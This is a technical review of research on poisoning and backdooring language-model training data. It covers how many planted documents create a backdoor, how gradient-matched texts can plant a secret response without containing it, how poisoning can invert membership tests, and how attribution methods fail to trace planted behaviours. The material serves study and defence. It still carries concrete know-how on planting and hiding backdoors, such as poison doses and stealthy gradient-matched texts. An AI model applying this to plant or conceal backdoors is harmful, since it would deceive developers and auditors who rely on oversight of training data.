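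In nearly all of Wei and colleagues' tests, the same number of copies left a weaker trace in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. They conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset, and they recommend larger datasets to protect sensitive text. The effect is well supported, but its cause is less clear, because the copies were also further apart in the longer run, which gave the model more time to forget each one before the next. All of these tests measure memorisation of text, so the result may not hold for backdoors or dispositions.

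Wei and colleagues trained two further models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, which changed what the models learned. When a prompt gave most of a biography and asked for one missing fact, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose the right answer 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on many paraphrases did better. Varied documents may therefore work better for planting a behaviour that should appear in new situations. However, models trained on paraphrased exam questions did no better than chance on the originals.

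### When the data appears

Wei and colleagues also trained six models, each with the planted text confined to one half or one quarter of the run. The finished model had not memorised the text when all the copies appeared in the first quarter, but when they all appeared in the last quarter, it had memorised more than when they were spread over the whole run. Checkpoints saved during training showed that memorisation rose while the text was appearing and faded afterwards.

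Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) later got a different result in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, which used 50 billion tokens. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with the one from AI2's own run of this stage, which used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. In the finished model, documents inserted early had left about as strong a trace as documents inserted late.

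Banaei and colleagues measured the effect throughout training and found that early documents started with a much stronger effect than late ones but lost most of it. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps had a peak effect of 0.084 on the log-probability per token, and 21% of this was left at the end. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the peak was 0.022 and 82% was left, so both groups ended with an effect of about 0.018. Later documents changed the model less because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, but their effects also had less time to fade.

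In Wei and colleagues' runs, the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may be one reason late text had the advantage there. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the learning rate in their banking experiment. Someone testing the finished model therefore needs to know the training schedule to tell whether a weak effect comes from weak data or from data that appeared at the wrong time.

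Effects that last to the end of pretraining can survive later training. Banaei and colleagues put both models through AI2's full post-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect remained.

### Effects on text that nobody planted

To check for interference, Wei and colleagues trained three smaller models, each with only one group of planted items: the copyright texts, the private information or the benchmark questions. Each model's results on its own group matched those of the model trained on all three. This is good evidence that the groups did not affect one another, but the comparison could not detect interference between items in the same group.

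Such interference occurred with ELLie, a set of questions about sentences with words left out. Many of its examples share the same first sentence, but Wei and colleagues assigned each example's number of copies separately, so closely related examples got different numbers. The ordinary models scored near zero on this test, while the models with planted text scored above 50% even on examples that were never in their training data. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution. They could have avoided the problem by giving all examples with the same first sentence the same number of copies.

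Interference can also lower a score. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other sentence than on questions unrelated to anything planted.

Banaei and colleagues measured effects of this kind across a whole subject area. About 90% of the text they inserted came from scientific papers on the website arXiv. On average, inserting a paper raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.3% compared with its matched partner. The partners were never inserted, but they also became about 4.3% more probable per token than in AI2's run, because training on some papers made the model better at predicting others. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since two of AI2's runs with the data in different orders showed almost no average difference of this kind. A researcher who compared the inserted papers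 only with AI2's model would have combined the two effects and attributed both to memorisation, even though the larger one came from training on other papers.

Comparing each paper with its partner solves the problem for memorisation, because both belong to the same subject area and the shared effect largely cancels. Pairing also makes weak evidence useful when there is enough of it. Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of those left out, even with AI2's run as a reference. But 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the data.

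The same comparison would be a mistake in a study of dispositions. If documents about flattery make a model flatter users in situations that none of the documents describe, the researcher wants to measure that wider change. Subtracting the change in matched situations left out of training would remove most of it. The researcher instead has to compare whole models trained with and without the documents, and one training run with randomly chosen documents does not provide that comparison.

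## Backdoors and secret responses planted in pretraining data

Whether a few documents can shape a model trained on trillions of tokens depends on whether their influence fades as the rest of the data grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch and found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data. But in the Hubble models, planted text had a weaker effect when the clean data grew fivefold.

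### A fixed number of documents

Earlier researchers usually described such attacks by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, for example 0.1%. On that view a larger dataset is safer, because the attacker would have to write more documents. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the dataset grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset, and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

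The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They had the models continue 300 new texts with and without the trigger, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50.

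The backdoor never worked with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 it worked at every model size and dataset size. In those runs, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned documents needed is near-constant, but testing three doses can't show that it is exactly constant. The smallest number that works lies somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could have risen by up to 2.5 times without the tests detecting it. But if the share of poisoned text were what mattered, the number would have had to grow 43-fold, as the data did.

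### What changes the number

In the main comparison, the larger models also trained on more data. If larger models learn more from each document, this difference could hide a real effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore also tested a single model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, which they trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its pretraining from a saved copy and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned texts the model had trained on so far.

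Souly and colleagues also started from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. With the same learning rate, each copy learned the backdoor after about four batches. These batches contained only poisoned text, so four of them held about 4,000 texts, far more than 250. Packing poisoned texts into the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text to learn the backdoor.

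The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Across five runs of each setting, the number of poisoned examples determined success whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. They fitted these results with a curve in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. On that curve, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about 17% more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000, though they warn that other curves could fit similarly well.

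The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 training examples, dividing it by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the count matters more than the share, but the count was about ten times higher than for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a complex behaviour planted in pretraining. In a single run, even 2,500 poisoned documents had little effect after post-training.

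Later training can remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the trigger almost stopped working. A researcher who tests only the finished model could wrongly conclude that the poisoned documents had never influenced it.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show this most simply with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. When they tested the classifier on these other digits with the patch added, it mistook 9.8% of them for a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits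 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

In the first dataset, the classifier could have learned to predict 7 from either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The clean pictures ruled out the shapes, leaving only the patch. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and unrelated text did not produce it.

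An experimenter who trains a model only on a suspicious set of documents could therefore find no effect, even though the same documents would create a backdoor as part of a larger dataset. A test that only looks for interference among the planted items would miss this interference between planted and ordinary data.

### Does the result conflict with dilution?

The Hubble experiments by Wei and colleagues, in which planted text faded as the data grew, differ from the backdoor experiments in several ways.

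| | Backdoor | Memorised text in Hubble |
|---|---|---|
| Planted item | Varied documents that share one trigger | Copies of a particular passage, biography or question |
| Number planted | 100, 250 or 500 documents | Up to 256 copies of each item |
| Test score | Rise in perplexity after the trigger | Loss on the text, choice of the right answer, or recall of missing details |
| Growth in data at a fixed model size | Fourfold | Fivefold |

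The dose explains part of the difference. Hubble's highest dose, 256 copies, is close to the 250 documents that created the backdoor. At that dose, Wei and colleagues' loss test had an AUC of 1.00 for book passages and biographies, even when the model trained on 500 billion tokens. Dilution had an effect at lower doses, where memorisation was still incomplete. Souly and colleagues might also have seen this effect in the backdoor experiments if they had tried several doses between 100 and 250.

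Results also depend on what is measured. In one of Wei and colleagues' models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower its loss detectably, but the model got better at reciting such passages word for word only with 16 or more copies. A test of whether a behaviour appears at all could similarly miss a gradual weakening. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, instead measured the damage that corrupted text does to a model's predictions on clean text. This damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

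The planted items also differ in how much other training data resembles them. A rare trigger almost never appears in clean text, so ordinary training does little to change how the model responds to it. A planted biography resembles millions of other sentences about people, and training on those sentences adjusts many of the same parameters. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly. A rare trigger doesn't protect a backdoor completely, since further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

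Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical reason why dilution might matter so little. They solve a model of a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of data. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. If the neuron can only weigh fixed features of the input, the strength needed for a given success rate follows

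α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can also learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength needed follows

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. The theory still predicts that a trigger of fixed strength will fail once the share is small enough, so it explains slow dilution better than it explains a constant count.

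The two findings therefore probably don't conflict. Wei and colleagues showed that a fixed number of copies can lose influence as the data grows, but they didn't show that influence depends only on the copies' share of the data. Souly and colleagues showed that one kind of backdoor needs about the same number of documents over a wide range of dataset sizes. A direct test would plant backdoors and memorable facts in the same models, at many doses and with several amounts of clean data.

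It is less clear which pattern a disposition would follow, since it has no rare trigger to shield it from ordinary text. The nearest evidence comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which reports experiments with planted online discussions that favoured one of two competing entities. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity more often by 3.0 percentage points when the discussions made up 0.001% of the tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%. The preference shifted gradually, with no sign of a threshold. These figures don't show whether a fixed number of discussions would have the same effect in a larger dataset.

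### A secret response that is absent from the data

Anyone who suspected one of these backdoors could search the training data for the trigger and find the documents responsible. Such a search would fail in *Winter Soldier*, where Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response without including either sequence anywhere in the training data.

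The method was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained a model on the dataset. The owner randomly generates a secret prompt of 256 tokens and a short secret response, then makes training texts that push a model towards the response without containing it.

To do this, the owner takes a model trained on clean data and computes the gradient g(secret) for predicting the secret response after the secret prompt. The owner then searches for other texts whose gradient points in nearly the same direction, by maximising

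cos( g(secret), g(planted text) )

This cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is close to 1, training on the planted text should change a model in much the same way as training on the secret. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted the probability of each possible token at each position and then drew the text from these probabilities.

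They mixed the planted texts into ordinary data and trained new models from different random starting parameters. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens, of which fewer than 500,000 (0.005%) were planted. The models' benchmark scores did not noticeably change. For the largest model, the test of the secret responses gave a p-value of about 10^−55.

### Where the p-value comes from

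The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the model's training had nothing to do with the secret. As with a canary's exposure, the random draw removes the need to train clean models for comparison.

Suppose a model never trained on the planted texts. Given the secret prompt, it ranks all 49,136 tokens in its vocabulary by probability. The owner drew the first token of the response uniformly at random, so whichever tokens the model prefers, the chance that this one is among its top 20 is

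20 / 49,136 ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,500. The owner then adds the correct first token to the prompt and repeats the test for the second token. Since the owner drew each token independently, the chance is the same every time. The number of hits T among m tokens therefore follows a binomial distribution:

P[ T ≥ t ] = Σ (from j = t to m) C(m, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(m−j), with q = 20/49,136

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tokens out of m. Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets with five response tokens each, so m is 20, and an untouched model would average 0.008 hits. The table shows how quickly the probability falls.

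| Response tokens in the model's top 20 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 0.008 |
| At least 2 of 20 | 3 × 10^−5 |
| At least 5 of 20 | 2 × 10^−13 |
| At least 10 of 20 | 2 × 10^−29 |
| At least 17 of 20 | 3 × 10^−55 |
| 20 of 20 | 2 × 10^−68 |

A p-value near 10^−55 thus corresponds to about 17 hits out of 20. Trying every cut-off from the top 1 to the top 20 and reporting the best result would multiply the p-value by at most 20, which hardly matters for a value this small.

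A tiny p-value doesn't necessarily mean a strong effect. In another experiment, Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets with one-token responses and counted a hit when the response was among the model's top ten predictions. They made the planted texts with models of three sizes and tested each set on a model with 135 million parameters. The p-values were about 8 × 10^−4, 2 × 10^−7 and 3 × 10^−11, corresponding to one, two and three hits out of four. Three hits are very strong evidence of influence, even though the planted texts failed for one of the four secrets.

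The calculation rules out luck, but 10^−55 is not the probability that the conclusion is wrong. A programming error or a leaked secret is far more likely than that.

### Influence without resemblance

Searching the training data for the secret response would find nothing, even though the planted texts caused it. We know they caused it because the response was random and only those texts depended on it. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that the data behind a behaviour must contain examples of it. A method that compares gradients might find the planted texts, since Bouaziz and colleagues built them to have the right gradient, but a method that compares wording could easily miss them.

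The planted texts were not well hidden. They read as jumbled words, and the published example repeats fragments of the secret prompt. A standard quality filter rejected all of them, so a company that filters its data might remove them without knowing what they were for. To make the texts, the owner also needs to know the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and train a separate model. The experiment shows that training text can influence a model's output without resembling it, but not that this is common in ordinary data.

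### Poisoned data can mislead membership tests

The Winter Soldier models also gave a high probability to sequences they had never trained on. A membership test based on high probability would wrongly flag those sequences as training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused such mistakes in *What Really is a Member?*.

Researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 canaries, and held back another 500 canaries for comparison. In one version, a text counted as a member of the training data if it shared a run of seven tokens with any training text. To hide a member, they replaced the matching training text with one that still shared seven tokens with the member but left little other trace of it. To make a non-member look like a member, they added ten texts that shared no such run with it but affected the model much as training on it would have.

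The best of five tests, which compares the loss with that of a reference model, had an AUC of 0.647 before the poisoning and 0.089 after, meaning it then ranked non-members above members about 91% of the time. A method that pools evidence from many texts also failed. Its p-value rose from 0.007 to 0.999 for real members and fell from 0.952 to below 0.001 for non-members.

The attack also worked when only exact copies counted as members. This answers the possible objection that the test was right to miss a text sharing only seven tokens with the training data, because such a text is hardly a member. Mangaokar and colleagues then poisoned only the non-members, and the AUC of the same test fell from 0.625 to 0.022.

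They also prove that better tests are more exposed. Let A be the average score of members minus the average score of non-members. Then

A(poisoned) + A(clean) ≤ δ

where δ measures how imperfectly the poisoned texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a test that separates the groups by 0.3 on clean data can be off by at least as much in the wrong direction on poisoned data. The test has only the model to go on, so it can't distinguish two texts that change the model in the same way.

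### Does a random secret escape the problem?

Mangaokar and colleagues chose their targets before making the poison and did not test randomly drawn secrets. Drawing a secret at random protects against false alarms as long as nobody who adds to the training data knows it. Even if an attacker made a model favour certain nine-digit numbers, a number drawn independently would still be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The same reasoning applies to the response tokens in *Winter Soldier*.

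The protection weakens once the secret is public. If a news site prints a random number in an article, anyone can copy the number elsewhere or write text that makes a model favour it. A high rank would still prove that something in the training data depended on the number, but it would no longer prove that the model trained on the article. Keeping the response private, as Bouaziz and colleagues propose, makes it harder for others to write text that makes a model favour it. But someone could copy the planted texts into another dataset, and a model trained on the copies would give the secret response without having used the owner's dataset.

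Choosing the number at random also does not prevent a missed detection. Someone who sees the article could publish many versions with different numbers, which might weaken the model's preference for the real one. A developer's quality filter could accidentally have a similar effect.

A privacy auditor must also keep anyone who can add to the training data from learning which canaries were included until training is over. Mangaokar and colleagues could reverse the ranking because they knew which canaries were included and treated the two groups differently. In a one-run audit, coin flips decide which canaries are included. An attacker who doesn't know the results can make the canaries harder to detect, but can't systematically make the excluded ones look included.

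## Triggers planted in reinforcement learning data

Most of the planted items described so far were fixed texts that a model learned to predict. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. ChatGPT's goblins probably came from this stage. An auditor can still hide a random string in the material used here, but learning it does not raise the model's reward. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) therefore planted a link between a marker in a document and a way of responding. Its test can show that documents affected a model, but not which ones. Nautiyal planted his secret word to test whether existing methods can trace a behaviour to particular training examples.

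### Why a random string leaves little trace

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a program checks four answers to a maths problem and only one is right. If the right answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the advantages are 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

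Fine-tuning raises the probability of a given training text, and membership tests look for this effect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* that reinforcement learning has no fixed text for these tests to score.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, compared how much models memorise short Python programs through direct fine-tuning and through reinforcement learning. After direct fine-tuning, a model could complete 17.6% of the programs almost word for word. When the programs were instead used to train a reward model, which learns from ratings how to score answers, and only the prompts were used in reinforcement learning, the figure was 0.9%. In a separate test, a model memorised fewer than 0.5% of its reinforcement learning prompts after 70 passes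 through them. A reward is a single number, so it carries little information about the text used to produce it.

However, a model can retain text it memorised before reinforcement learning. One model could still complete 43–47% of the 319 programs it had memorised in fine-tuning after reinforcement learning on other data. A string that a finished model reproduces may therefore come from an earlier stage of training.

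Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model and the same 64 maths problems. They held back another 64 problems and tested whether the model's loss on the written solutions separated the two sets. Two rounds of fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.491 to 0.908. After a matching amount of reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.494, no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning had changed the loss considerably, but by the same amount for both sets.

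The model's behaviour did differ between the sets. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 14.1% of the training problems and 13.2% of the others. Afterwards, it solved 17.0% of the training problems and 8.8% of the others. The evidence for this gap is weak, since the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues got a clearer result by building a membership test from such changes. They compared how often a model and its version from before reinforcement learning solved each problem, and how differently the two worded their answers. The test had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 in four set-ups, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for tests based on the probability of a text. It was close to guessing on problems that both versions always solved. This fits the formula for the advantage, because the model learns nothing from a group of equally good answers.

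Reinforcement learning can still make a model repeat text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues prompted an open model with only the opening of its chat format. The model produced some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word, and many of those questions had become more probable during that training, one rising from about 10^−11 to 10^−5. The study didn't compare them with similar questions left out of training, so some of the rise could come from the model becoming more familiar with maths questions in general. But the word-for-word copies are a good reason not to assume that this stage leaves no text behind.

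### A marker, a rating and a way of responding

Chen and colleagues at Google wanted to check a promise that many AI companies make to business customers. When a customer uploads a document, asks a question about it and rates the answer, the company may train on the question, answer and rating, but it promises not to train on the document. Outsiders cannot check this directly.

In their design, an auditor poses as a customer and plants three things:

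- a marker with a random code, near the start of the document
- an instruction in the question to insert a certain pattern into the answer if the document contains the marker
- the pattern itself, which can be a row of emojis, repeated punctuation or a meaningless string of capital letters

When the marker is present, the auditor then gives slightly better ratings to answers that contain the pattern. In the experiments, a simulated customer approved 60% of reasonable answers and 40% of poor ones, judged with the pattern removed. For marked documents, the pattern shifted the chance of approval by at most ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues also kept the average rating about equal for marked and unmarked documents, so the reward model could not simply learn to prefer marked ones.

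The instruction is needed because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Without the instruction, a model would almost never produce a random string of capitals, so the ratings would have nothing to reinforce. A common word would appear often enough, but the reward model could hardly detect whether the marker mattered.

After training, the auditor takes new documents and measures how much the marker raises the probability of the pattern:

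s = average of [ log P(pattern | document with marker) − log P(pattern | same document without it) ]

Both terms use the same question and the same beginning of the answer. Using probabilities lets the auditor detect a small change without generating thousands of answers, but some companies' services don't reveal probabilities.

The effect was small. In models trained on the documents, s averaged about 0.08 for question answering and 0.12 for meeting summaries, so the marker made the pattern roughly 8% and 13% more likely. The reward models had a much stronger preference, scoring the pattern 0.48 and 0.53 points higher when the marker was present. Chen and colleagues conclude that 17–23% of the preference reached the final model, but this comparison is loose because it divides a difference in log-probability by a difference in reward points.

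### What the detection rates measure

For each of the two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models with reinforcement learning, half with documents and half without. About 1% of the examples contained a canary. They set the threshold for s so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without documents.

| | Questions about documents (RepliQA) | Meeting summaries (QMSUM) |
|---|---|---|
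| AUC (also called AUROC) | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Detection rate at 10% false positives | 67% | 60% |
| 90% interval for the detection rate | 33.3–76.8% | 43.1–70.5% |

The wide intervals matter more than the exact rates. The reported group sizes are also inconsistent, with 50 models per group in the main results but 30 in a later table that repeats the RepliQA figures. A rate of 67% could be 20 out of 30 models, rounded, but no whole number of models out of 50 gives that rate.

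For comparison, Chen and colleagues hid a string canary of ten random tokens in the documents and tested whether training had made the tokens more probable. The AUC was 0.537, and the test flagged 10% of the models trained on the documents, the same as the false positive rate. The behavioural canaries therefore detected training that the string canary missed.

In one group of models, the reward model and the final model both had documents in their training prompts, and in the other group neither did. When Chen and colleagues planted no canaries, the AUC was about 0.5, so training on documents alone doesn't raise the score. The result is good evidence that training on documents can pass on a planted link between a marker and a response. The experiment did not test whether an auditor could tell if a particular document was included.

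For the same reason, the detection rates give no useful ε for a single record. A detection rate of 67% with 10% false positives would imply an ε of at least ln(0.67/0.10), or about 1.9, if the groups differed in one record, but they differed in every record that had a document. In a dataset of 31,000 records, the size that Chen and colleagues cite for OpenAI's InstructGPT, group privacy would reduce the bound to about 0.00006 per record, even before allowing for sampling error.

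A flag is also weaker evidence than the detection rate suggests. If one company in 20 broke its promise, only about 26% of the flagged companies would have done so, because false alarms from the other 19 would outnumber correct flags.

A real auditor would also struggle to set the threshold, because doing so requires models known to have trained without documents. The auditor could instead compare the planted code with random codes that were never used, much as the news site compares its number with all the others. But in Chen and colleagues' design, the instruction in the question names the marker, and the company is allowed to train on questions. Training on the questions alone could make the code rank high, so the auditor would have to reword the instruction.

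The size of the signal depended mainly on what the auditor planted. Strings of capitals worked best and punctuation worst. The signal weakened when canaries made up 0.5% of the examples and almost disappeared at 0.1%. At 1%, an auditor would need to plant hundreds of rated conversations in a dataset of tens of thousands, and the company's filters might remove some of them. Chen and colleagues varied the share of canaries without separately varying the amount of other data, so it is unclear whether a fixed number of canaries would be enough in a larger dataset, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors in pretraining.

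### Estimating influence without retraining

Someone who discovers an unwanted behaviour in a model usually wants to know which training examples to remove. The direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this takes as many training runs as there are examples. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing each example from a single trained model.

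The idea is to give example k slightly more weight and work out how the trained parameters would shift. If B is a number that measures the behaviour, the estimated change in B per unit of extra weight is

influence of k ≈ −∇B · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

∇ℓₖ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and ∇B is the gradient of the behaviour score. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the total loss changes as the parameters move. −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ is the estimated shift in the parameters after training converges again, and multiplying it by ∇B gives the estimated effect on the behaviour.

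The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. It also requires the inverse of H. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, H has more than two quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate the inverse or leave it out.

Leaving it out gives gradient similarity, which estimates the effect of a single training step on the example:

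influence of k ≈ −η ∇B · ∇ℓₖ

where η is the learning rate. Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇B is (3, 1), ∇ℓₖ is (−2, 0) and η is 0.01. The step moves the parameters by (0.02, 0), which raises B by 0.06. An example whose gradient is at right angles to ∇B has no estimated effect. Bouaziz and colleagues used the same principle in reverse when they searched for texts whose gradients matched that of a secret response.

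TracIn adds up this product over several saved copies of the model. Other versions use the cosine of the angle between the gradients so that long gradients do not dominate. TRAK compresses the gradients and roughly corrects for the missing Hessian.

These shortcuts can give very different results from the full formula. Li and colleagues computed both kinds of influence accurately for a small image classifier and found that the two rankings of the examples were nearly unrelated. An example can have a large effect on the next training step but almost none once training has converged again.

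### Planted behaviours as an answer key

When researchers plant the examples that cause a behaviour, they can check whether a method that ranks training examples by their influence on that behaviour puts the planted ones at the top. They can't check this in ordinary data because nobody knows which examples caused the behaviour.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three language models on 5,000 examples, of which 250 taught a backdoor. They scored how well each method ranked the planted examples by average precision, which is 1 if all the planted examples come first and about 0.05 for a random order. None of the existing gradient methods scored above 0.12 for the backdoor, although some did better at finding harmful examples. One reason for the low scores was that short answers have larger gradients, so some methods ranked examples partly by length. A new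 method, which combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with a gradient at the start of the answer, scored 1.00.

That score may exaggerate how well the method finds causes. The planted examples and the test prompts all began with the same trigger, so a method could find the planted examples by their resemblance to the test prompts. In a later paper, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues, largely the same team, made the task harder by adding decoys that contained the trigger in a context where it had no effect. A simpler method based only on internal similarity picked these decoys about twice as often as random selection did.

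TracIn did best on this harder task, with an average precision of 0.87, against about 0.1 for a random order. It reached that score when the behaviour was measured by the model's raw output for the wrong answer's token, but only 0.48 when it was measured by the loss on the whole response. Removing the tenth of the data that the better version ranked highest and retraining the model cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. This shows that the method had found examples that contributed to the backdoor, and had not just matched the list of planted examples.

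An attribution method that does well on one task may not do well on another. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the source of facts, and no method was best at all three. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the real effects of removing or reweighting data.

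### Tracing a secret word in reinforcement learning

All of these tests used supervised training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) already uses influence scores to filter the answers a model learns from during reinforcement learning, so it matters whether the scores work there too. Nautiyal released his secret-word experiment in October 2026 as BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for checking this.

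A model with 1.5 billion parameters was first fine-tuned on ten examples that answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". It was then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for 1,000 steps, and wrote 16 answers at each step. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a bonus, which they earned if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the answers that earned the bonus.

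An earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training, provides evidence that such answers teach the behaviour. Removing the rewarded answers cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing answers at random had no effect. Each run used 20 test prompts, so the smallest drop is only three prompts. In one run the model still gave the secret word on about 65% of prompts after the removal, presumably because of the initial fine-tuning. The test therefore measures what reinforcement learning added.

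Nautiyal ranked all the answers with several methods. For each method, he took the same number of top-ranked answers as had earned the bonus and counted how many were correct. As a control, he also ranked the answers by gradient length, which uses no information about the behaviour.

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
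| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| TRAK-style method | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| Gradient length only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Random order | 8.7% | 10.0% | 8.1% |

Gradient length alone, the control, did better than every other method in two of the three runs. Without that control, the first three rows would look like a success, at about four to five times the rate of a random order.

This follows from the formula for the advantage, under which a group of answers contributes nothing to the gradient when they all earn the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so steps with the bonus tended to have larger gradients, and the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something.

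The methods also could not distinguish between answers within a step, because Nautiyal recorded a single gradient for all 16 answers in each step. In the early steps that changed the model, 43–47% of answers had earned the bonus, and every method scored within about three percentage points of that rate.

This problem is partly specific to GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group. In Li and colleagues' supervised experiment, ranking by gradient length was barely better than a random order. A control that is useless for one kind of training can be decisive for another, so it is worth running every time.

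Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer. His logs did not include the original text, so he generated new answers from a copy of the model saved at step 100. He tested whether each method ranked an answer containing QZXBT above one without it from the same group. By step 100, 82–93% of answers contained the word, so an answer without it had a low probability under this model. Ranking the answers by their average log-probability worked at least as well as any gradient method.

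After he corrected for this, the results varied from run to run. The AUC was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 for gradient direction, and 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74 for gradient length. When he generated a fresh set of answers from the second model, the AUC for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is consistent with guessing. No run met the standard he had set before the experiment, which required direction to clearly beat both chance and gradient length.

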